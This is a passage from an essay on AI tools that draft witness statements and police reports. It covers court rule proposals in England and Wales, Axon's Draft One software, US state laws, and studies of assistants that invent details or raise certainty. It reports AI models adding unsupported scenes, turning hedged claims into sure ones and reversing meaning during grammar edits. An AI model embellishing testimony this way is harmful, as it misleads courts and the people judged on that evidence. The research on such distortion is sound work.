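England and Wales has been moving in the same direction. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. For trial witness statements prepared with a lawyer, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Deleting "I think" from the collision statement would count as strengthening, and adding it to a sentence the witness was sure of would count as diluting.

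The Civil Justice Council proposed lighter rules for other documents. Lawyers could use AI for legal arguments and for *statements of case*, which set out each side's claims, as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility. The Council suggested the same for witness statements that are not for trial. Treating these statements like legal arguments is a little strange, because they are still supposed to report what somebody knows. The judge may also decide before anyone can question the witness, as with urgent affidavits.

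The consultation closed in April, and by July the working group behind the report had found broad support for leaving legal drafting to lawyers' existing duties. Respondents disagreed about witness statements. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*, some feared that AI would "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that were not immediately apparent. The working group replied that many of these concerns were not new, and was still considering whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination might be enough without a declaration.

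It decided that they were not. The final report appeared in late October 2026 with 15 recommendations. Under one of them, as Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports, witnesses of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Expert witnesses could use AI for substantive content if they explained it in enough detail for others to test their evidence. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* adds that the working group rejected a general duty to name the tools used. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft a practice direction to put the recommendations into effect.

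The interim proposal expressly covered any rephrasing, whereas under the final one, the test is whether AI affected the substance. The working group stressed that it cared about "the result of such use" rather than the tool. The final test is more lenient in one way, since correcting a comma doesn't affect the substance. But "influenced" could also cover a chatbot that writes none of the statement. If the chatbot asks "Did anyone mention the car's speed?" and the witness then remembers the neighbour's remark, the chatbot has influenced what the statement contains.

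### Lawyers already rewrite statements

An obvious complaint is that the rule holds AI to a standard lawyers have never met. Solicitors usually prepare witness statements, and few witnesses talk the way their statements read. Leggatt's criticism in *Gestmin* was about human lawyers.

Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, accept that witnesses need not type or draft their own statements. Police officers write up statements from what witnesses tell them, and lawyers may suggest further topics to cover. But Dolan and Hill say the contents must accurately reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, and the witness must read and adopt them.

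In *R v Jerome Gibson*, a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the most impactful *victim personal statement* possible, a statement to the court about how a crime has affected the victim. He wanted the highest sentence and a text that would "make a judge or reader weep". In September 2026 the Court of Appeal called this "deplorable". It held that the statement had not increased the sentence, because the sentencing judge had recognised it as rhetoric and relied only on limited facts that the victim had actually described, such as the attacker's balaclava.

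Dolan and Hill conclude that the court objected to the officer's corruption of the evidence, not to the technology. A human ghostwriter with the same instructions could have done the same. That supports the complaint about double standards, but the case also shows that having a record is not enough. The officer gave Copilot a genuine transcript, and the statement drew on what the victim had said, but it was written to persuade and in a voice that was not hers.

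A defender of the own-words rule can also point out that a chatbot, unlike a solicitor, can't sign a certificate or lose its licence. A solicitor who drafts a trial statement under Practice Direction 57AC must certify that it complies with the rules, and can face professional discipline for misleading the court. This difference is a good reason to require a responsible human, but less obviously a reason to ban AI where a lawyer checks every line against the interview record and signs for the result.

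### Where grammar ends and evidence begins

Nearly everyone wants to allow spelling corrections, and the interim report treated grammar correction as an "administrative" use that raised no concern. But the Civil Justice Council thought that Practice Direction 57AC probably did not let a lawyer use AI to correct a witness's grammar or put their evidence more clearly.

The confusion is understandable, because correcting a witness's grammar can change their testimony. Suppose a witness who is still learning English writes "When I look up the car go through the red light." An AI correcting this has to choose a tense. "The car was going through" means that the witness saw it happen, while "the car had gone through" means that they worked it out afterwards. Both are grammatical, and the witness may not notice which one they have signed. A human editor would face the same choice but could ask the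 witness what they meant.

The final report's test deals with this better than a ban on rephrasing, because it distinguishes a changed tense that alters the evidence from one that doesn't. But whoever applies the test cannot tell from the finished statement what changed. Reed Smith's *AI believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* warns that once AI has been used, a court may be unable to separate cosmetic help from substantive influence. The witness has the same difficulty, and could honestly declare that AI had not influenced the substance because they had not spotted the change.

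### People who need help with writing

The own-words rule is hardest on people who struggle to write and can't afford a lawyer. A company director has a solicitor to turn an interview into clear paragraphs, but someone representing themselves may have only a chatbot, which the rule stops them from using. Judge Klein's reasoning in *Godwin* leaves some room for an exception, because he relied partly on Jason and Lucie being sophisticated people with no good reason to use ChatGPT. A witness who struggled to write would have had a better reason, though the judge would still have wanted to know whose words he was reading.

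One reply is that a statement doesn't need to be well written. The witness will usually have to answer questions aloud, and a plain or clumsy account prepares the court for the person who will appear. Practice Direction 57AC also allows unrepresented people to prepare statements from written questions and answers, provided they avoid leading questions where possible and keep a full record. That helps someone who can answer "What happened next?" but can't organise four pages, though it helps less if they don't know which questions to ask.

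People who speak another language have more protection. Their "own language" can be any language they speak well enough to give evidence in. If they write in a foreign language, the party relying on the statement must also file a translation. The Civil Justice Council did not want to discourage unrepresented people from using AI to translate, and asked whether to allow public translation tools if the parties could check the result. This is sensible because the original remains available for comparison. If a witness has a chatbot polish their broken English and then deletes the first version, there is no original to check against.

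Neither report settled how unrepresented people may use AI, because that was outside the working group's remit. The final report recommended urgent work on guidance for them. Until that guidance exists, unrepresented people, who have the most to gain from AI drafting, are the least able to tell whether a court will hold it against them.

### Arguing about the declaration

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned that declarations would produce side disputes about how someone wrote a statement instead of what happened. The risk is real, particularly with a word as broad as "influenced". An opponent who cannot discredit a witness's account could demand the chat history and argue about every changed adjective.

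The working group kept the proposal fairly narrow, with no general declaration for legal arguments and no general duty to name tools. Having no declaration also has a drawback. Jason and Lucie disclosed, however vaguely, that they had used an AI tool, and the judge became more cautious about their evidence. A witness who had kept quiet might have avoided this. With a compulsory declaration, anyone hiding such help would at least have to make a false statement.

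A declaration cannot settle the dispute once an opponent challenges it, because it is only the witness's word about what the software did. The notes and the first draft are much better evidence. The Civil Justice Council's interim report warned that statements prepared using AI could mislead unless there was a requirement to keep the notes or audio of the interview. With such a record, anyone can compare the cyclist, the light and the neighbour's remark with what the witness originally said.

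## The view that AI may draft from a preserved record

On a middle view, an AI may write a statement for someone else to sign, provided others can check where each claim came from. In this *source-bound drafting*, every claim must trace back to the source account or to a preserved record of the event, such as a recording. Somebody must keep the AI's first draft, and the signer must confirm the text before it goes out in their name.

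Under this view, the signer is still responsible for the statement, but a signature alone is not enough. Unlike the own-words rule, this view restricts the claims, not the wording, so an AI may smooth a witness's sentences if it doesn't add to or strengthen the witness's claims. An applicant for a protection order in Washington State could have an AI turn her chat answers into a statement, as long as the court could see the chat. An assistant told only to "decline politely" would not mention a prior commitment, because the instruction doesn't include one.

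This view depends heavily on what counts as tracing a statement to the record. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes two errors that would pass a loose test. In a research project at Carnegie Mellon University, an AI was told that an assault victim was not taken to a medical facility, but not why. It reported that the victim had *refused* to go. In Utah, an officer reportedly uploaded a recording made while a film was playing in the background, and the resulting report described the officer turning into a frog. The frog presumably came from the film, so in a sense it traced back to the recording. A useful test must therefore also cover who was speaking, how they knew and how sure they were.

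Police reports are the largest test of this approach so far, because many officers already record their work on body cameras.

### From body camera to signed report

Axon, which makes the Taser and dominates the American body camera market, launched Draft One, software that drafts police reports, in April 2024. The officer chooses a recording, and the software transcribes the audio and sends the transcript to an OpenAI language model, along with Axon's instructions on what a good police report looks like and when to ask the officer for more detail. The model writes a narrative in the first person, as if the officer had typed it.

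Draft One does not use the video. Axon's chief executive told the Associated Press that the company had experimented with having AI describe the images too, but decided the technology was not ready (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024, *Cops are using AI to write reports*). If a man silently raises his fist, the model has no record of it unless someone mentions it aloud.

Draft One leaves bracketed blanks in the draft where the officer can add observations, although the officer can also just delete the blanks. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the officer should also correct anything the software misunderstood. The officer then signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it and made any edits needed to match their recollection. They then paste the text into the police report. In some places they also certify the report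 under penalty of perjury.

Axon lets departments test whether officers read their drafts by planting a silly sentence, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, for the officer to remove. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that Axon's chief executive admitted most agencies did not want this feature. Axon also set Draft One by default not to handle felonies or arrests, but its executives said most departments using it had lifted that restriction and were using it for every kind of incident.

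An officer can truthfully make the acknowledgement even if the report includes a detail they do not remember at all, because it requires only that the report be consistent with what they remember.

### The colour of a car

Sergeant Matt Gilmore of the Oklahoma City police spent nearly an hour with his dog, Gunner, searching for a group of suspects. Writing the report would normally have taken him another 30 to 45 minutes, but Draft One produced one in eight seconds. He told Murphy and O'Brien that it was "100% accurate" and better than anything he could have written. It even included another officer's mention of the colour of the car the suspects had run from, which Gilmore did not remember hearing.

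The claim about the car's colour came from the other officer, who may have seen the car or may have been repeating what somebody else had said. The recording is good evidence that the officer made the remark, but it can't show that the remark was right. Gilmore may have heard it and forgotten, or he may have been too busy with the dog to take it in. Either way, he remembered neither the car's colour nor anyone mentioning it, so he lacked the personal knowledge that American courts require of a witness and couldn't confirm from memory that this part of the report was accurate.

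He could have played the recording back. He would then have known what his colleague said, but so would anyone else who listened to it.

The colour still belongs in the report because it might help someone find the car. If the colour was blue, a source-bound draft could read "My body camera recorded another officer saying that the car was blue". "I heard another officer say that the car was blue" would claim a memory Gilmore did not have, and "The car was blue" would omit that the information came from a colleague.

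This detail was probably harmless, but Stanley describes a more dangerous case. An officer who searches someone without legal grounds might later find a justification in background audio that the officer didn't hear at the time. Suppose the camera picks up a bystander saying a man has a gun. If the report puts that remark just before "I searched him", readers will assume the remark prompted the search. Each sentence would be based on the recording or on what the officer did, but the report would mislead readers about what the officer knew when the search took place.

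### The officer who was not there

In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that they would not accept any report narrative produced with the help of AI. Theirs was the first US prosecutors' office to publicly announce such a refusal, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025).

In the memo, which GeekWire obtained, chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark described an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. He thought a busy officer could easily miss such an error. The officer would then testify at trial that the report was accurate, and the defence would prove otherwise. The officer would blame the AI, but no draft would exist to show where the mistake came from. The officer could not show that it was an oversight rather than a lie, and prosecutors might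 have to tell defence lawyers in later cases about the false report.

Axon replied that Draft One works strictly from the audio transcript and that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report. That makes the signing officer responsible for the report, but it doesn't address Clark's expectation that conscientious officers would miss small errors.

EFF investigated Draft One in 2025 and found that the software erased the first draft when the officer closed the window. This was deliberate, as an Axon product manager had said in a public discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. One of his colleagues compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report they type. EFF objected that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors. The objection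 is a good one, because the sentences an officer deletes while typing are the officer's own.

Erasing the draft can also help a dishonest officer. EFF later pointed out that an officer whose testimony contradicts their report can say "the AI wrote that". The honest officer in Clark's example would say the same thing, and the court would have no good way to tell the two apart.

Axon kept logs, but they recorded only that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. Even finding the reports could be difficult. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

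### Utah's disclaimer and California's first draft

Utah and California both passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. The table compares Utah's law, set out in the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*.

| | Utah (SB 180) | California (SB 524) |
|---|---|---|
| What the report tells its reader | That it contains AI-generated content | That AI wrote all or part of it, and which programs the officer used |
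| What the officer confirms | That they have read and reviewed it for accuracy | That they have reviewed it and the facts are true and correct |
| The AI's first draft | No duty to keep it | The agency must keep it for as long as the official report |
| Other records | None required | Who used the AI, and which footage it drew on |

Utah's law warns readers about the AI but gives them nothing to compare the report with. California's comes much closer to source-bound drafting.

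Suppose a police report says "The man admitted hitting his brother. He made a threatening gesture." If the AI's first draft contains only the first sentence, the officer must have added the second, and a lawyer can ask the officer what the gesture was and where the officer was standing. The first sentence came from the AI, so the lawyer should check it against the recording. Perhaps the man said "yeah" while the officer was talking, only to show that he was listening, and the AI took it as a confession. EFF gives both the gesture and the "yeah" as examples of what nobody can resolve once the draft is gone.

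Comparing the two texts shows who wrote each sentence, but not whether the officer thought about it. An officer may have left "The man admitted hitting his brother" unchanged because they remembered the confession, or because they did not read that far.

The California law also has a loophole. It defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence" and does not expressly require agencies to keep later drafts. An officer who disliked the first draft could generate another and submit that. Anyone comparing the report with the saved draft would then mistake the AI's new sentences for the officer's. Keeping every AI draft would close the loophole but add paperwork.

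Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tried out a tool called ADA, which drafted witness statements from interviews. The force found that it had to disclose every version of the transcript and the statement. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, describe one ADA draft that called a woman "of average height" with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. They warn that even if police correct an invented detail like this, the defence could use the old draft to suggest that the witness had changed their story.

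Under California law, only the signed report counts as the officer's statement, not the draft. This makes sense because nobody has adopted the draft yet. The same rule for witnesses would let courts see an AI's mistakes without blaming the witness for them.

A saved draft also has to reach someone who will look at it. Ferguson notes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that more than 95% of American criminal cases end in plea bargains. In many minor cases, the police report is the basis for the charge, the plea and the sentence, and nobody may ever compare it with the recording.

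### Slanted instructions

A preserved record should also include the instructions given to the AI. In *R v Jerome Gibson*, the interview and the draft would have shown only that Copilot wrote dramatically. The officer's instructions, which Dolan and Hill quote, showed that he wanted it to. Calder and colleagues warn that without the instructions, a court may ask whose version of events a statement gives.

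A case in Derbyshire may depend on the same kind of evidence. In June 2026 the county's police announced a criminal investigation into whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases", as quoted in Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). That could mean inventing evidence outright, but the details in Irish Legal News' *England*, which come from unnamed sources, are closer to what happened in *Gibson*. The detective allegedly told a chatbot to make victims' statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support charges. Prosecutors are reviewing several rape convictions.

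These are still allegations. Nobody had charged the officer by late August, when Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported that the head of the national police AI centre had told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of AI, including preparing court statements.

The company that sells the software can also give it instructions, and police and defendants may never see them. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that these companies have a reason to influence what reports say about their other products. Axon sells Tasers, for example, and might prefer reports to mention them rarely or flatteringly. Stanley doubts that any vendor is doing this yet, but he found an earlier case of a vendor trying to influence reports. Vigilant Solutions, which sold licence plate readers, had a training slide recommending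 that police leave its equipment out of reports where possible. Motorola Solutions later bought Vigilant and now also sells an AI product for writing police reports.

Tracing claims to their sources would not catch this omission, because every claim in a report that leaves out the Taser could still be well supported. Someone would have to start from the recording and look for what the report left out, which takes much longer than checking the report's sentences.

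### Whether the tools save time

Police departments buy these tools mainly to save time. The software wrote Gilmore's draft in eight seconds, but in a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, officers with Draft One finished their reports no faster than officers without it. According to Techdirt, the officers using it spent a good deal of time cutting irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding important facts that the AI had missed. Most of them still thought it had made them faster. The department stopped using it in 2024.

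An ACLU post on the research also mentions a 2025 study in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. These are only two studies, and the results may depend on the tool and on what an officer's reports usually look like. Some departments say Draft One has saved them a lot of time.

The Manchester result is partly encouraging for source-bound drafting, because the officers seem to have spent the time they saved on checking and correcting the draft, as signers should under this view. It would be more worrying if a department's officers really did finish their reports in eight seconds.

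The evidence so far weakly suggests that AI assistance makes reports less accurate, so accuracy doesn't seem to justify slower reports. The same ACLU post describes a study in which 92 senior police officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports had involved AI and saw no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Accuracy was one of five qualities they rated, and the result was only moderately strong statistically (p = 0.038). The ratings also measured how accurate the reports seemed to the officers, rather than how accurate they were.

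### What the microphone misses

The main objection to drafting from a recording is that it captures what was audible but not what the officer perceived or believed. Stanley's 2024 paper points out that officers use all their senses and also judge whether someone seems hostile or meek, frightened or bold. These impressions can matter a great deal in law, because a court may have to decide whether an officer had good enough reason to stop or search someone, and even a complete transcript might not include that reason.

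Some officers have started describing aloud what they see so that the microphone picks it up. This at least records their impressions at the time, before an AI drafts the report. But an officer who knows the AI will draft from the recording may also start saying things to get them into the report. "He's reaching for something" could be an honest observation or an excuse prepared in advance, and the audio won't always show which.

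Draft One leaves blanks where the officer can add what the microphone missed, but the officer fills them in only after the AI has written its account. Stanley argues that reading the draft can change the officer's memory, a risk that researchers tested in a 2026 experiment on AI police reports. Before such software, a court had the recording and the officer's separate recollection. If the officer remembers the AI's summary of the recording instead, the recollection will agree with the recording, but this will prove very little because the recollection is no longer independent.

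In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) contrasts a narrow view of the police report, as a tool for processing cases, with a broader one in which it also holds police to account. According to Stanley, Ferguson argues that having to write down the reasons for a search reminds officers that they need reasons. An officer who fills in blanks in a finished story gets less of that reminder.

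The best reply is to have the officer give an account before seeing the draft. Stanley suggests that officers describe the incident aloud and that software transcribe their words and tidy them a little. The department would keep the audio alongside the report. Stanley opposes Draft One, but he thinks this arrangement would solve many of its problems. Speaking is also faster than typing for most people.

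An AI could then draft from both the officer's account and the body-camera recording, as long as it kept them apart. Gilmore would have described the search without mentioning the car's colour. The draft could add the colour from the recording and say that another officer had supplied it. Anyone could then check Gilmore's own account and see that he had not remembered it.

The two records would sometimes disagree, and defence lawyers would use that. An honest officer might forget something obvious on the recording and look careless or worse. Courts would have to accept that people forget things, as they must with every witness. An officer could also lie in the first account, but would find it harder to tailor the lie before knowing what the microphone had caught.

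A witness with no recording can also make a record first. The witness to the collision could type or dictate everything they remembered, save it, and only then ask an assistant to draft a statement.

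## Do assistants add or strengthen claims?

Suppose the witness to the collision has saved their notes and asks an assistant to turn them into a statement. Whether a cyclist appears in the statement, and whether "I think" stays in, depends on what assistants usually do with the material people give them. Researchers have mostly studied this in other kinds of writing, including memoirs, medical notes, scientific findings and political opinions. These are imperfect substitutes for testimony, but they let us compare what an AI wrote with the material it was given.

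### A memoir written from almost nothing

In the summer of 2025, the author Heather Renze used OpenAI's models to draft a gift book about her life, with 366 first-person entries, one for each day of a leap year. Each entry told an anecdote and drew a lesson from it. According to the surviving records, the models received a template, two sample entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for the day. They did not receive her memoirs, so they had to come up with the anecdotes themselves.

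A year later, AI auditors checked the main scene of every entry against her two memoirs, 353,000 words of her other writing and talks, and a few smaller records. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) sorts the results into four verdicts.

| Verdict | What it means | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The person or setting is real, but nothing supports the scene | 227 | 62.0% |
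| Unverified | Nothing in the records matches the scene at all | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The scene conflicts with the records | 19 | 5.2% |

The auditors could not verify any scene in 354 entries (96.7%). The other 12 drew mostly on facts about Renze's public career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee, or on stories she had told in public for years.

The contradicted entries often started from something true. Renze had lived in a motorhome at Disney World, but one entry mentioned a trip there "with the kids", and she has no children. She had lived on a sailboat in Mexico, but another entry falsely said she had sailed across oceans. The cyclist in the collision statement is also an invented detail in a real setting.

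A claim marked "unverified" or "weak" may still be true. Most of what happens to people leaves no record, so a real conversation that Renze never wrote about would fail the audit. The records disproved only 5.2% of the scenes. But the models had been told so little that even a true anecdote would usually have been a lucky guess, and therefore unsupported.

Renze could have settled most of the doubtful cases, but she ruled on only four points. AI made all the other judgements. Two more AI raters each rechecked 60 entries, and agreed with the original audit about whether the scene was verified in 57 and 59 of them. This is only somewhat reassuring, because high agreement is likely when nearly every entry fails. The raters were much less consistent in distinguishing "weak" from "unverified". One entry said "At Evernote, I was working 80-hour weeks". The records confirm the job but not the hours.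 The first audit labelled the entry unverified, while both later raters labelled it weak.

The audit also covers only one person's life, and its prompt encouraged invention by asking for a personal anecdote without supplying one. The 96.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an assistant would do with a witness's detailed notes. It is more relevant to a student who gives a chatbot a list of exam results and asks for a personal statement about overcoming adversity.

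Renze also had two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, each write 60 of the entries again from the same thin material. None of the 120 new entries contained a verified scene. GPT-5.4 then wrote entries for the same 60 days using excerpts from Renze's own writings. Its instructions were to use only what the excerpts supported, not to invent people or events, and to say when it did not know. Of these entries, 10 passed and 50 (83.3%) failed.

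That last figure probably overstates how badly the model did. A simple keyword search chose the excerpts, so some days may have come with no usable story. The raters also had to mark an entry "unverified" if it asserted nothing they could check, so an entry that honestly left out the anecdote would have failed too. But they rated 26 of the 50 failures "weak", meaning the model added unsupported details to a real setting despite the instruction not to.

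### Notes for a doctor to sign

AI scribes give a better idea of what happens when the drafter has a full record. They listen to a medical consultation and draft a note, which the doctor signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some consultations were recordings of real doctors with actors as patients, and others came from existing research collections or were written for the study. AI reviewers looked for errors in the 565 notes, and two other AI reviewers then tried to refute each reported error. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

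Some errors were inventions. When a patient's name was inaudible in the recording, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Other errors presented plans as already carried out. One note listed a heart tracing as done that day, though the patient still had to book it.

The errors most like the witness's "I saw" came from telephone consultations. Two of the three scribes wrote up what patients had said on the phone as the findings of a physical examination. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The patient may have described the rash accurately, but the note presented it as something the doctor had seen, so the next doctor to read it would trust it more than they should.

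The 31.3% depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged. Fox and colleagues had a sample of the suspected errors reviewed under strict and lenient instructions about what counted as an error, changing nothing else. The share that the reviewers accepted rose from 9.3% under the strict instructions to 79.0% under the lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The strict count seems to include few false errors, since a doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But both also thought that every rejected error they saw was genuine, so the strict count probably misses many errors.

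Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, got a similar figure by asking doctors about their own notes. In a 2024 Californian pilot, doctors rated 356 drafts, typically about four hours after the visit, and reported problems in about 32% of them. Omissions were the most common problem, at 18%, and 11.5% of the drafts had invented content. The match with the other study may be partly luck, because the two studies defined errors differently and these doctors relied on their memory of the visit, whereas the other study's AI reviewers had transcripts.

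### From "may" to "is"

An assistant can also keep every fact but make the signer sound more certain. In one radiology report, a doctor wrote that extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to chronic lung disease, among other possibilities. When asked to paraphrase this, a small open model called Qwen3 attributed the space to lung disease without qualification. This is the same change as deleting "I think" from the sentence about the red light.

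Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. If *c* stands for how certain a text sounds, the change made by a rewrite is

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

*Certainty distortion* is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Distortion is upward when δ is positive, meaning the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, and downward when δ is negative. If half of a model's rewrites sounded more certain than the source and half sounded less certain, its distortion rate would be 100%, even if the changes averaged out to zero.

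Since *c* can't be read directly from a text, Belem and colleagues gave both texts to a judge, the model GPT-5.4 mini, without saying which was the original, and asked which one stated its main finding with more certainty. They asked twice, with the order reversed, and counted the pair as a tie if the judge chose a different text each time. They also asked 129 people about 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly with each other, and the judge matched their average opinion somewhat better than a typical individual did. The measure therefore seems reasonable on the whole but unreliable for any one sentence, and it counts slight changes that many readers would miss.

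Five small or older models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The table shows how often they changed a sentence's level of certainty.

| Task | Lowest rate among the five models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Rewrite it as newspaper reporting | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% | 38.3% |
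| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On science, however, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often. On radiology, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it. Sources that expressed a lot of doubt were the most likely to be strengthened. Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences sound surer.

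People also change how certain a finding sounds. When Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to human-written news reports on the same findings, 23.9% differed in certainty from the original. That is well below the models' rates for newspaper writing, though the journalists may have had information that the models lacked.

When models paraphrased their own output five times, the scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round, but the radiology sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. Practice Direction 57AC already tells lawyers to keep drafts to a minimum to protect the witness's memory. This result suggests a second reason, because each new version a witness requests from a chatbot may drop another "I think".

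Telling the models to be careful helped only partly. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the certainty as it was. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper writing. The instruction about certainty also brought increases and decreases roughly into balance. That removes the overall bias, but a signer's own sentence may still be among the roughly 40% that changed.

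Asking older models for accuracy has also backfired. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) reports that doing so roughly doubled the odds that a summary would turn a narrow finding into a general one.

Larger models had the same problem in a follow-up test on two of the tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the certainty of 46% to 70% of the newspaper rewrites and 19% to 27% of the radiology paraphrases. The direction of the changes was less predictable. GPT-5.4 raised the certainty of 15.1% of the scientific findings it turned into news and lowered it in about twice as many, but nearly all of its changes to radiology sentences were increases.

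None of this was testimony. Radiology is probably the closer match, because a radiologist, like a witness, describes one particular case that the model knows nothing else about. Belem and colleagues suggest that the models may have distorted radiology less because they had no familiar version of the claim to fall back on. But most testimony starts as speech, which has its own ways of expressing doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) finds that AI summaries of Japanese YouTube videos about health tended to drop conversational hedges. Formal expressions of doubt increased, but not by enough to make up for the loss. An assistant would remove hedges like those in a witness's "I think, sort of, maybe red."

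Published writing also shows signs of the same change. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in the abstracts of machine-learning papers after language models came into use. The drop is consistent with the experiments, but academic writing style also changes for other reasons.

### Opinions that sound stronger

Readers form an impression of the writer as well as of each claim. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested how AI drafting changes that impression. In their first study, 1,501 people in Britain each rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words on each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version based on the rating, the reasons or the person's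 paragraph. The participants edited the AI's version until they felt it reflected their opinion, and chose which paragraph they preferred.

Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, they rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in the AI versions. Confidence ratings rose 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unusually unsure, but only 2.6 points for those who already sounded very confident. The confident writers had less room to rise, but the effect is still worrying for testimony, because a court needs to tell a hesitant witness from a sure one.

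The changes were smaller when the model had more to work from. Across the 20 qualities that readers scored on such scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had seen only the agreement rating. It fell to 6.0 when the model was asked to improve the writer's full paragraph, and to 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite it. Bullet points helped surprisingly little, with an average shift of 10.2. Notes like the collision witness's look more like bullet points than a finished paragraph.

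The writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Yet when Röttger and colleagues asked the writers about possible effects of AI help, most disliked the idea of sounding more extreme.

A writer might reasonably decide that the AI had put their opinion better than they had. Opinions can be vague until someone words them, and people are free to adopt stronger ones. A witness reporting the colour of a traffic light doesn't have that freedom. The study, which used models from mid-2025, also measured impressions, so a paragraph could have seemed more confident because it was better organised, even if no single claim was stronger. The writers had little at stake, and people with more to lose might edit more.

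### Edits that were supposed to be small

A cautious user might write the whole text first and ask only for corrections. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Three models revised the essays under various instructions, including an instruction to correct the grammar without changing the content.

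One student had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When editing the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, dropped "perhaps", and added that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". These changes made the conclusion sound more certain and reversed the student's reasoning, so that it no longer supported the conclusion. A student who asked for help with grammar would have had no reason to check for such changes.

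It is unclear how often reversals like this one happen. Abdulhai and colleagues measured change mainly with a program that places similar texts closer together. Under every instruction, the models moved the essays further than the students had when revising their own work, and moved them all in much the same direction. This distance can reflect changes in style as well as meaning. The models had also received a teacher's comments on each essay, some about content, so even the grammar edits were made with a hint that more needed fixing.

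In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and about half could use an AI model. Those who relied on it heavily took a neutral position 68.9% more often than those without it. Röttger and colleagues found almost the opposite, that AI made opinions seem more extreme. One possible reason is that the writers in the Röttger study had already given the AI an opinion, whereas people who let a model write most of an essay may never have told it what they thought. Heavy users also chose to rely on the model, and may already have cared less about the question.

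### Stories told in the first person

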